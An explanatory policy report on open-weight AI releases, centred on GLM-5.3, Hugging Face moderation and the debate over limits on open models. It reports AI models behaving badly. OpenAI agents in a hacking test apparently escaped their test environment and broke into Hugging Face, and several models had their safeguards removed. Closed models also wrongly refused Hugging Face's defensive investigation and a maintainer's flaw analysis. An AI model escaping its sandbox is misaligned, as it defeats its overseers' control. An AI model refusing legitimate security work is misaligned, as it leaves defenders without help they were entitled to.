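According to the framework that Tse and colleagues wrote with Z.ai, selected security partners used the model first, in controlled settings. Z.ai then gave ordinary customers access through its own service, and released the weights last.

Z.ai released the weights of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash on 27 August under the permissive MIT licence, and those of the full model on 28 August under a custom licence. Cornelißen describes the custom licence as close to MIT, with one unusual clause. Before using GLM-5.3 commercially, a company that sells access to hosted models and whose group earns more than $10 billion in any 12 months must pass a security review that Z.ai conducts and whose scope it decides.

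The clause applies to the largest cloud companies, which already have the staff and systems to monitor their customers. Monitoring is weakest among smaller hosts and people who run the model privately, but they don't need a review.

In early September, Hugging Face showed 410,074 downloads of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in the past month, and the model card linked to 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones. On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic concluded that Z.ai had released the model without meaningful safeguards, and that this significantly increased the hacking ability available to criminals. They added that defenders could benefit too.

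In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed, which its uploader had advertised for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker found in November that the same uploader still offered another version of GLM-5.3 without refusals, although users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Other uploaders were advertising models for attacks, and one group said it had tested its version by generating ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left the others up.

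### What the two-week delay could achieve

The delay gave Z.ai's partners time to look for flaws in their own software before attackers had copies of the model that nobody could monitor. It also gave Z.ai a chance to cancel the release if the tests went badly, which it could not do after 28 August.

Evidence of what the partners achieved is hard to find. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. But Z.ai published that total on launch day, so none of those discoveries came from the delay.

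Two weeks is also a short time to repair software. Security researchers often give a manufacturer 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details, and users then have to install the fix. Anthropic gave defenders a longer head start by restricting access to its Mythos Preview model in April. Its partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, by Anthropic's count. Defenders with access to Mythos Preview therefore had over four months, including those two weeks, to prepare before anyone could download GLM-5.3.

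Z.ai could also have used the delay to train the model to refuse more requests, but any such training had little visible effect. According to The Straits Times, Irregular reported in October that GLM-5.3 refused none of its offensive tasks, and Anthropic's researchers got around the model's safeguards with simple techniques. Neither test compared the launch version with the published one, so the launch version may have been more compliant. Cornelißen concludes that outsiders can't judge what the delay achieved.

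Z.ai could not use the delay to keep control of the model, and it acknowledged on X that it would be unable to control how people modified or used the weights. The delay also did not protect the method behind the model's new abilities, because a well-funded group could already have attempted similar training on the public weights of GLM-5.2.

OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to stay registered while they use the companies' best hacking models. Cornelißen doubts that publishing GLM-5.3 helped attackers as much as headlines suggested, because anyone who can afford the hardware could also have paid about $20 for access to a hosted model. But he accepts that no provider can block someone running a private copy.

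### Hugging Face's rules

Once the weights were public, Hugging Face had more influence over how they spread than Z.ai did. According to Tse and colleagues, the main remaining places to apply controls are distribution platforms and the businesses that deploy models.

Hugging Face stores files and runs demonstrations called Spaces, which let people use a model in a web browser. If it deletes a file, new users can't get the model from that page, but earlier downloads still work. If it shuts down a Space that runs on its own machines, that service stops for everyone.

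Hugging Face's content policy bans material "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. It also bans content intended to generate malicious code. Uploaders must take steps beforehand to reduce the risk that others will use their content to create child abuse or terrorist material. ConductAtlas notes that Hugging Face can remove content and suspend accounts, and that users who disagree can complain by email.

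The word "designed" is hard to apply to modified models. Removing a model's refusals makes it more willing to write malware, but also to answer medical questions or test a company's defences. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that it simply turns a model into "an answering machine". By that reasoning, a modified model breaks the rule only if its publisher intends it for attacks, and the clearest public evidence of that intent is the model's description.

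This may explain the October removal, since the deleted model's description openly stated its purpose, but it doesn't explain why other models with similar descriptions stayed up. GitHub has a broader rule, which covers projects that "encourage, promote, support, or suggest" making sexual images without consent or some other harmful material. GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* lists a project's configuration and marketing among the things its reviewers may consider.

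An uploader can get around a rule about marketing by rewriting the description, but the rule still has some value because it makes attack tools harder for beginners to find. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, similarly told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals can remove a model's safeguards themselves, but that this is different from distributing the result to everyone.

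Hugging Face also works with the company Protect AI to scan models for malicious code, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. The scan protects users from files that would attack their computers, but it does not test whether a model will help someone carry out an attack on others.

### AI Forensics' audit of image tools

The best evidence about how Hugging Face enforces its rules concerns sexual images. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* makes consent a central principle, and the policy prohibits sexual content that involves minors or was created without explicit consent. In July 2026 the European nonprofit AI Forensics published *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), an audit of tools that could break this rule. The audit describes three tests.

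The first looked for safeguards. On 25 June the researchers collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of task, up to 100 for each, and used a language model to read the source code of the nearly 500 that produced images or video. Only 3% checked their output for explicit content, and none checked the user's request or uploaded picture.

The researchers acknowledge that the language model may have misread some of the code. A Space might also send requests to an outside service with its own filter, which might not appear in the Space's code. These errors could change the 3% figure somewhat, but they are unlikely to hide widespread moderation.

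The second test examined the models behind the nine image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked as most relevant. The researchers gave each one an AI-generated picture of a person and asked for a topless version, without disguising the request. Seven complied. Nine is a small sample, but these were among the tools a visitor would see first. Stan (2026) notes in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests.

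For the third test, the researchers set up their own image-editing Spaces, which returned an error message instead of a picture, and recorded what people asked for. In a week, the Spaces received 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages, and 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the uploaded picture, and 6.7%, or about 53, targeted a minor.

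Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they did not advertise their Spaces as sexual. The figure could also be too high for image editing in general. To protect privacy, they collected no account details, so one person who kept rewording a failed request could have contributed many submissions. People may also have been trying little-known Spaces because better-known services had refused them. The result is strong evidence that some people seek this abuse on Hugging Face, but it doesn't measure how many do.

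Hugging Face reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers adopt and said it was working on the problem. It also said that it could not technically filter requests or scan outputs across the whole platform. Senator Maggie Hassan quoted both statements in a letter published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) and asked the company to explain the technical limits and report how many tools it had removed. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that in France, the children's commissioner Sarah El Haïry referred the findings to the European Commission, the police's online reporting service and the media regulator.

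In a follow-up, AI Forensics disputed the claim about technical limits. Bouchaud and Faddoul found in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* that 83% of the 55 most popular image-editing Spaces used Gradio, a framework that usually lets other software send requests to a Space. A moderator could therefore send each Space a test photograph automatically. One program would check whether the result was sexual, and another whether the face still matched the original. The researchers built such a system and found several Spaces that could undress people in photographs.

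The method can miss sexualised pictures of clothed people, and it can't detect tools that create images of a celebrity without an uploaded photograph. It tests what a Space can do and doesn't filter each user's requests, so Hugging Face could be right that universal filtering is impractical. But the company doesn't need universal filtering to find and remove the worst tools.

In December 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* had already found dozens of models explicitly designed to create pornographic images of female celebrities. Their file names made their purpose obvious, so Hugging Face could have found many of them with a simple search.

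Nvidia's deal to buy Hugging Face could change how the hub is moderated, but it is too early to know whether moderation will get better or worse. Nvidia can afford many more moderators, and a large public company has more to lose from a scandal or a lawsuit. But Nvidia also sells the chips that run these models, so it profits when people use them more. CBS News reports that it was among more than 70 companies that signed a July letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. To show that its ownership had improved moderation, Nvidia could publish how many models Hugging Face removes, why, and how quickly.

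### Three earlier withdrawals

Developers and dataset publishers have tried to withdraw open releases before. Three cases from 2023 and 2024 show what happened to the copies.

| Release | Why the publisher withdrew it | Did copies persist? | Did a corrected version replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-5B, an image dataset (withdrawn December 2023) | Researchers found links to suspected child abuse images | Yes, among people who had already downloaded it | Yes, in August 2024 |
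| Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator (August 2024) | Runway gave no public reason | Yes, and other users put copies back on Hugging Face | No, though newer models existed |
| WizardLM-2, a language model (April 2024) | The developers had skipped a required toxicity test | Yes, and other users soon reposted it | No |

LAION-5B, a list of billions of captioned links to images on the web, came closest to a successful recall. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023) that some links led to suspected child abuse images, and LAION, the German nonprofit that compiled the list, took it offline. Child-protection groups then helped LAION identify 2,236 links to remove, according to LAION's announcement, *Releasing Re-LAION 5B* (2024).

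People who still had LAION's old list of image links could compare it with the new one and delete the entries that were missing from the new list. Those entries included tens of millions of harmless links, so the comparison didn't reveal which ones led to illegal images. However, LAION could not make anyone delete them, and cleaning the list does not change models already trained on the old one.

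One of those models was Stable Diffusion 1.5. The company Runway deleted the standard copy from its Hugging Face page almost two years after the model's release. In *IEEE Spectrum*, David Evan Harris and Dave Willner asked whether the model's connection with child abuse images was the reason, but Runway did not confirm this. The deletion inconvenienced legitimate users by breaking some software that fetched the model from Runway's page, until programmers pointed it to another copy. It did not stop people who had already saved the file from using it.

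WizardLM-2 is the best example of how quickly a developer has to act to recall a model. Researchers at Microsoft published it in April 2024 and withdrew it within about a day. They said they had accidentally missed the toxicity test and would re-release the model after completing it, but they never officially did. Others had already copied the weights, and the main version's open licence allowed them to share it. The case shows how hard a recall is, but no evidence emerged that the model was especially toxic, so it doesn't show that this recall was necessary.

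Copies also move from one hub to another. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes an archive of models from Civitai, a hub for image generators, with links to copies on Hugging Face. Someone who could no longer find a model on Civitai could download it from Hugging Face instead. To prevent this, hubs would need to share lists of removed files, and even then an uploader could avoid a match by changing a file slightly.

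### Evidence of real misuse

The evidence of harm from open models is strongest for sexual images. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) identified almost 35,000 downloadable model variants that imitate particular people, mostly on Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022, and 96% of the variants targeted women. Some of those imitated were Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Many of the variants' descriptions signalled an intention to create intimate images without consent. The study counted downloads, so it can't show how many images people made.

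In August 2026, the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. Open-source agent software can also run on closed models, so the attackers may not have used an open-weight model.

Some prominent warnings concern what attackers could do. In August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that open-weight models with hacking skills close to the best would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Stokel-Walker reports that George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference in November that such abilities were now available to anyone. OpenAI sells competing models and CrowdStrike sells protection, so both benefit when customers take these warnings seriously, although the warnings may still be right.

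The attack on Taiwan and these warnings don't show how often criminals use open-weight models. Anthropic's tests showed that GLM-5.3 can build working attacks on known browser flaws, but not whether criminals were using it that way. Attackers may be doing so undetected, or may not need to while simpler methods still work.

### How Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 after its own breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a hacking test escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with advanced closed models. CBS News reports that Claude Opus and Fable blocked its attempts to reverse engineer what the attackers had used, because their safeguards misclassified the work as an attack. Hugging Face then used the open-weight GLM-5.2.

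Accounts differ on what the model contributed. Shen (2026), in *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*, credits it with helping to contain the attack, and SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) also describes it as being used against the attacker. Axios and CBS News describe an investigation of the breach. An investigation can show which systems an attacker reached and which passwords to change, but saying the model helped with that is a smaller claim than saying it helped stop the attack.

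The case is still good evidence that a defender can need a model that won't refuse. Investigators have to analyse malicious code, and it is hard to tell from the code alone whether the user is an attacker or a defender. A company that runs the model itself can also keep records of the attack, which may contain passwords and customer data, on its own machines. Cornelißen mentions a second example from August, in which a commercial model refused to help an open-source maintainer analyse a flaw in their own software.

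Neither example shows that defenders need unrestricted public weights. Closed developers could give verified security teams a version with fewer refusals, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do for some organisations. This works only for teams that register before an emergency, and a volunteer who maintains a small project may never register. Hugging Face also has a commercial interest in open models, but several outlets reported its account, and the company had an obvious reason to use whichever model worked.

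The breach also complicates the comparison between open and closed models. The agents belonged to a closed developer, which controlled its weights and was running its own test, and an open model helped the victim afterwards. Closed weights didn't prevent the breach, though they make it easier to stop a model once someone notices a problem.

### What incident records miss

Most public records of AI incidents depend on someone noticing the harm and a journalist reporting it. For example, the OECD incident monitor's entry on the Hugging Face audit, *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026), is an AI-generated summary with a classification based on a news article. The entry combines findings about many tools and possibly thousands of victims, so a count of entries would give it the same weight as an entry about a single fake video.

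Misuse of closed models is also easier to discover. If the people Anthropic banned over possible biological weapons work had used a private copy of GLM-5.3 instead of Claude, there might be no record of it. A database with more incidents involving Claude than GLM would therefore be poor evidence that Claude is more dangerous.

Victims who notice an attack may still be unable to identify the model used. A phishing email or malware doesn't usually show which model helped write it, and the attacker may have used several. Victims of sexual deepfakes may never learn that the images exist. Journalists are most likely to write about celebrity victims, but only 3.6% of the requests that Bouchaud and Semenzin recorded concerned recognisable public figures.

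Defensive use is underreported too. A company that fixes a flaw with the help of GLM-5.3 has little reason to announce it and may prefer to keep the flaw secret. Attacks prevented by the repair leave no record. Z.ai is unusual in publishing a number, but its total of 2,400 counts flaws its models found, whether or not anyone has repaired them.

Better records would note which model was involved, how investigators identified it, whether someone had modified it, and whether the user ran it privately or through a host. "Unknown" should be an accepted answer, because investigators will often be unable to tell. Hosting companies and hubs could supply some of this information by reporting the accounts they close and the models they remove. Private copies would still be missing from the records until police or security researchers recovered them from attackers' computers.

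## Arguments for and against open release of capable models

Too much private use of models goes unrecorded for anyone to decide from incident records whether developers should publish the weights of their most capable models. People on both sides therefore argue mostly about what release makes possible, and many of them have money at stake.

### The July 2026 letter and who signed it

The most prominent recent case for openness is an open letter to American policymakers dated 24 July 2026. It accepts that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it opposes banning open weights and asks the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power.

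Reported numbers of signatories range from 25 to more than 270 because the list kept growing. The launch copy, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has 25 names. eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests* (2026) gives more than 50 on 28 July, and CBS News's figure of more than 70 probably dates from soon afterwards. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) gives 235 on 2 August, and the signature page, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), shows more than 270 on 3 August.

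OpenAI signed the letter after the launch. Two days before the letter came out, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, so OpenAI's signature doesn't mean that it considers them harmless. Anthropic was the only leading developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

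The number of signatories is weak evidence for the letter's claims, because Nvidia and several other signatories profit from open models, as Anthropic does from closed ones. Artzi (2026) complains in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest on all sides has kept the debate shallow.

### Four arguments for openness

The letter argues that people with the weights can examine a model more thoroughly than a hosted service allows, and that many examiners will find faults the developer missed. It concludes that openness may be one of the most important routes to safe AI, as it was to secure software.

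The first premise is well supported. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that some research on how models work internally requires the weights. Researchers with their own copy of a model can also repeat experiments later, whereas a closed developer may retire its model. Safety filters can make other studies impossible, such as one that simulated human behaviour and needed a model that would produce toxic speech.

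The comparison with software is weaker. When someone finds a fault in an open-source program, its maintainers can fix it and users can install the new version to protect themselves. If someone finds that a model will help build a weapon, an attacker has no reason to install the corrected model, so scrutiny probably does more for a developer's next model than for the one already released. In *Our position on open-weights models*, published on 27 July 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei disputes that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely.

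The letter's second argument is that wide access improves security, because attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need comparable tools to find weaknesses first. For example, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 after its breach, when closed models refused to help.

Amodei replies that equal access need not help attackers and defenders equally. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. He compares the defensive effort to Operation Warp Speed, the American crash programme for Covid vaccines. The argument for equal access is stronger in cybersecurity than in biology because the balance is less one-sided. An attacker needs only one flaw while a defender has to cover them all, but Kapoor and colleagues note that defenders have better access to their own systems.

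The third argument is that open release spreads income and control. A few companies control the best closed models and decide what they cost and what people may do with them, whereas open weights let other people run and change a model themselves. The blogger Scott Alexander thinks open weights could determine whether people enter an AI-dominated future as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs" (*Open Questions On Open Weights*, Astral Codex Ten, August 2026).

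However, downloading a model does not give people the means to make the next one. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training the Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices, and they doubt that open models will make the market for chips less concentrated. According to *Open Weight Durability* (2026), open releases almost certainly don't pay for themselves. They depend on heavy investment, prestige, light regulation and the lead that OpenAI and Anthropic hold over everyone else.

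Developers can quickly change their policies on open release. After keeping Muse Spark closed, Meta returned to open weights in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer and promised to open Muse Spark 1.2, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Users can keep the models they have, but they still depend on a few rich developers for better ones. The net effect of open release on competition is uncertain, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists it as a key gap in the evidence.

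The last argument is that some organisations need open models for privacy, because they can't send their data to an outside company and can run an open model on their own machines. The law firm Mishcon de Reya cites sensitive data analysis, regulated work and authorised security testing as examples.

This is a good argument for having open models, but not for releasing every model. A hospital that wants to summarise patient notes doesn't need a model that can break into a browser. Only the security testers need that dangerous ability, so limits on the most capable models would have little effect on most other users.

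### Anthropic's position

Amodei writes in his post that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main worry is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, and this worry applies whether or not anyone publishes the weights. He also worries about misuse and about models with harmful goals of their own, and he thinks open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones in these respects.

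He proposes three measures:

- The United States should stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling.
- Governments should act against industrial-scale distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of somebody else's.
- All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to pass through safety testing before release.

The testing would cover hacking, biology and alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended). Amodei thinks it would have to be global and include China. He would exempt less capable models built by start-ups and universities.

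Alexander finds this position ambiguous. He wrote that the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and that Anthropic did not say explicitly what should happen then. Tests of GLM-5.3 soon made the problem more urgent. Mandatory testing does little more than provide a warning if developers may still publish models that fail, and it amounts to a ban on some open models if they may not.

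### Three arguments for limits

One argument against open release is that only hosted models have a gatekeeper. If some abilities are dangerous enough to need one, developers shouldn't publish the weights of models with those abilities.

Modifying a large model takes skill, but that offers little protection. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of user: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to the original developer's. If one professional team removes the safeguards and publishes the result, ordinary users can download the modified model.

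Defenders of open release answer that providers' controls on closed models also fail. The July letter notes that closed models can be breached or misused in ways outsiders can't detect. Kapoor and colleagues add that searching software for flaws isn't necessarily misuse, so a provider may struggle to tell criminals from security staff. These are good reasons not to treat closed models as safe, but even unreliable controls stop some people from misusing them.

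Developers can't rely on trained refusals to make a dangerous model safe to publish, because users can remove them. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless". That is roughly true of refusals but too strong for safeguards that keep a model from learning sensitive knowledge, as the experiments on filtered training data showed. Amodei also sees promise in modular training, which stores such knowledge in removable parts.

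The third argument is that nobody can recall a model's weights once they are released. Developers sometimes misjudge a model, so they should want stronger evidence of safety before publishing its weights than before opening a hosted service. Tse and colleagues reach this conclusion and recommend treating an open model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one.

Users value open weights partly because they can't be withdrawn, and delaying a release withholds the model from people who would have used it well. The inability to recall a model is therefore a strong reason to test it before release, but a weaker reason never to release it.

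### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues, who included researchers from universities, companies and campaign groups, tried to make these disputes more precise by asking how much danger a release adds to what already exists. In its simplest form:

Marginal risk = risk if the developer releases the model − risk if it does not

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (Kapoor et al., 2024) sets out six steps for estimating how much risk open models add beyond closed models and existing technology. An analyst should identify the threat and the likely attackers, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, look for evidence that open models add to the risk, consider how easily defences could adapt, and state the remaining uncertainties. The paper applies these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and finds six incomplete.

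They also assessed the marginal risk in two cases. They judged it considerable for sexual images made without consent, because people could adapt open models to imitate a particular person and run them on a laptop or phone, and low for automated searches for software flaws. The second judgement is of little use in assessing a model like GLM-5.3, because they made it in early 2024, when they knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models this way, and assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools.

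Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't determine whether a model should be released. It doesn't weigh the benefits against the risk, and it can't cover threats that nobody has thought of.

Developers often argue that an open release adds little because closed models already provide the same help. Test scores can seem to support this argument. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge.

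But a closed model helps attackers only when its provider fails to stop them. Suppose 100 people want help with an attack, and an open and a closed model are equally capable. If the closed model's provider stops 80 of them, 20 get help. If 60 can run the open model, its release adds at least 40. If the provider had stopped only five, the release could add no more than five. The risk added by open release therefore depends on how well closed models' safeguards work, and Casper and colleagues consider the difference in risk between open and closed models still unclear.

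### How small increases add up

Marginal risk also depends on the baseline. A developer can measure the risk its model adds relative to a world without modern AI, or relative to the best models already available. The second comparison can make a long series of releases look harmless.

Here is an invented example. Criminals would carry out 20 serious attacks a year without modern AI. Each new open model adds four attacks a year to the total possible with existing models, and every developer follows a rule that allows a release if it adds fewer than five.

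| Release | Attacks a year afterwards | Added to existing models | Added to a world without modern AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24 | 4 | 4 |
| Second | 28 | 4 | 8 |
| Fifth | 40 | 4 | 20 |
| Sixth | 44 | 4 | 24 |
| Eighth | 52 | 4 | 32 |

Every release passes, but after the eighth there are 2.6 times as many attacks as at the start. A fixed limit of 40 attacks a year would have stopped the sixth release. The rule of comparing each new model with older ones is also easy to get around. A developer whose new model would add 12 attacks could publish three intermediate versions that add four each. Three developers could also release models in the same week and compare them with the same older models. If each model adds four attacks and they help different attackers, the total is again 12.

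The total doesn't have to rise this fast, because defences can improve. If defenders responded to each release by learning to prevent three more attacks per year, there would be 28 attacks per year after the eighth release instead of 52. The *International AI Safety Report* makes this point too, but recommends that companies or regulators set a stable limit on tolerable risk before measuring marginal risk.

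*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, use other companies' models as a baseline. Some of these frameworks let a company weaken its own safeguards if a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues observe that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules on the grounds that a competitor had more passenger deaths. Under such frameworks, an open release can make closed models less safe as well, and nobody can undo the release to restore the old baseline.

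Changing the baseline would help. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects comparing a new open release with the developer's previous one. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers at least state which kind of baseline they use. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends expressing risk in absolute numbers, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

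A fixed limit on total risk would be best in principle, but Williams and colleagues note that total risk is hard to estimate because catastrophes are rare. A more practical test is to compare people who use the new model with people who use no AI, and to use the same comparison for every release.

### Does the lag give society time to prepare?

Alexander puts the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open ones and expects the gap to last. He argues that if a danger appears first in closed models, society has about six months to prepare before anyone can download a model that poses it. He is unenthusiastic about open weights and thinks they probably won't be sustainable in the long run, but he sees no need to spend political effort on banning them now.

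His first premise is roughly right, though the measured lag for hacking is sometimes closer to four months. A software company can fix many flaws in six months, but that is much too short for the biological defences Amodei describes. The extra time helps only if the leading developers warn people or give defenders early access.

*Some thoughts on open-source AI*, an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, favoured open models lagging closed ones by a year or two, which it took to be the actual gap at the time. If open models seemed likely to catch up, it supported a mandatory period in which defenders could use a new model, perhaps through a hosted service, before the developer published the weights. The gap is now much shorter than the post favoured, which strengthens the case for such a period.

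Alexander also argues for waiting until something goes wrong. He says governments rarely act on warnings but react strongly after a disaster. He expects misuse to grow gradually, because AI will make biological attacks twice as effective before it makes them 1,000 times as effective. The first small attack would then cause governments to act before a large one was possible. He does not apply this argument to takeover by a superintelligent AI, which would try to hide its intentions until it was ready.

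He offers the best objection himself. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between the small improvement and the large one. Suppose terrorists attempted one every five years on average and the interval lasted six months. The chance of at least one attempt in that time would be:

1 − e^(−0.5 ÷ 5) ≈ 10%

Alexander replies that AI would also make attempts more frequent. If it made them four times as common, the chance of a warning would rise to only about 33%. These numbers are invented, but they show why he relies more on hacking to provide the first shock. Hacking happens constantly, so it is much more likely to provide a warning. It is harder to predict whether a wave of hacking would lead governments to restrict models that are dangerous in biology.

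A year earlier, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) had argued against waiting. It warned that society might discover it had crossed a dangerous threshold only after the model was public. A ban at that point would stop the next release, but people could keep using existing copies and improving them with further training and better software. Waiting is therefore reasonable if the model that causes the first shock is far less capable than one that could cause a catastrophe, but unwise if a single release could close most of that gap.

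### Would a ban leave only criminals with open models?

Alexander quotes the slogan "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". The argument is that law-abiding people would obey a ban while criminals would get open models anyway, so a ban would mainly deprive defenders of AI.

This argument is persuasive against a ban on using open models. Amodei makes a similar point about proposals to stop American companies from using Chinese ones, since the people he worries about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The argument also holds for models that are already public, because criminals can keep their copies.

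This argument is much weaker against a limit on future releases. Criminals can copy a published model but can't afford to train a leading one, so they depend on large companies to keep publishing. Alexander himself observes that people with an open model can use it but can't improve on it as a leading lab could. *Open Weight Durability* adds that Chinese developers might stop publishing weights if they overtook OpenAI and Anthropic, so the supply could shrink even without a ban.

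A limit in one country would do little while developers elsewhere kept publishing models. Defenders would also need an alternative, such as closed models that don't refuse legitimate security work. So the slogan is a good objection to a national ban on use, but not to an international agreement covering the few companies able to train such models.

### Middle positions

Many participants reject both a general ban and unconditional release. Casper and colleagues expect a good future to include both open and closed models, and Mishcon de Reya wants regulation to depend on capability and risk instead of openness alone. Amodei's testing proposal belongs here too. The most detailed scheme comes from Tse and colleagues, who sort models into three zones:

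| Zone | When it applies | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even for maliciously modified versions | Publishes the weights, with documentation and a way to report problems |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further protection | Releases in stages, or limits access to vetted researchers or a hosted service |
| Red | The model crosses a line for unacceptable harm, such as help with biological weapons | Suspends the release and evaluates the model again |

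A model's zone depends on its abilities, who could use it and in what setting, and how well society could withstand the harm. The same model could therefore move from yellow to green as defences improve. If a released model turns out to be red, the developer can only help others limit the damage.

The scheme handles modified versions well, but it leaves a lot to judgement. Tse and colleagues recommend weighing the factors together but give no formula, so a developer that wants to publish could persuade itself that its model belongs in a lower zone. They also recommend lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier. As the frontier advances, that would allow the release of increasingly dangerous models with little testing, much like the rule in the invented example. They partly guard against this by asking developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for a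 new threshold.

Özcan and colleagues would require developers to show that a model is safe before each step towards openness. Most models could stay fully open. For the most capable, they suggest giving downloads only to verified researchers, as some medical databases do, or letting people experiment in a controlled environment without receiving the weights. They accept that some future models may never be safe enough to open.

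Restricted downloads are the riskier of these two options because a single careless or dishonest recipient can make a model public. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's first LLaMA model to show how hard such restrictions are to enforce. Meta gave the weights only to approved researchers in February 2023, but the weights leaked online in early March. A controlled environment avoids this risk, but researchers then have to trust the developer to keep it running and to let them publish unwelcome results.

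## Laws and voluntary rules for open-weight models

A law on AI can bind a model's developer, the hubs and companies that host it, or the people who use it. Rules for developers work mainly before release, because a developer has little power over copies on other people's machines. Rules for hosts and users can keep working after a download, but only if someone detects violations. Most rules for general-purpose models bind developers.

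### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including developers based outside the EU. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat uploading weights to a public hub as placing a model on the market, so the Act covers most American and Chinese open-weight models.

Article 53 requires developers to keep technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of open-source models need only the copyright policy and the training summary. Lawmakers kept these two duties because published weights don't reveal what data a model was trained on.

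To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The guidelines rule out licences that forbid commercial use or add restrictions for companies with many users. The Apache licence of gpt-oss should qualify. GLM-5.3's custom licence may not, because it requires a security review for the largest hosting companies, though Z.ai could argue this is a reasonable safety measure.

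Developers lose the exemption if their model has "systemic risk", meaning it is among the most capable models and could cause large-scale harm. They must then test the model, including against deliberate attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. There is good reason to end the exemption for these models, because publishing the weights makes a model easier to inspect but no less useful to an attacker. According to the Act's preamble, developers may find it harder to comply after an open release. The duty to prevent theft also loses most of its purpose once anyone can download the weights.

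The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. For language models, a common estimate is:

Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used for each token × number of training tokens

GLM-5.3 uses about 39 billion parameters for each token, so by this formula it would reach the threshold after about 43 trillion tokens. Alibaba reported training Qwen 3 on about 36 trillion tokens, which is close enough that GLM-5.3 could be on either side of the threshold. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is probably below it. Its 2.1 million chip-hours of training would amount to about 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations even if every chip had run constantly at its rated speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second.

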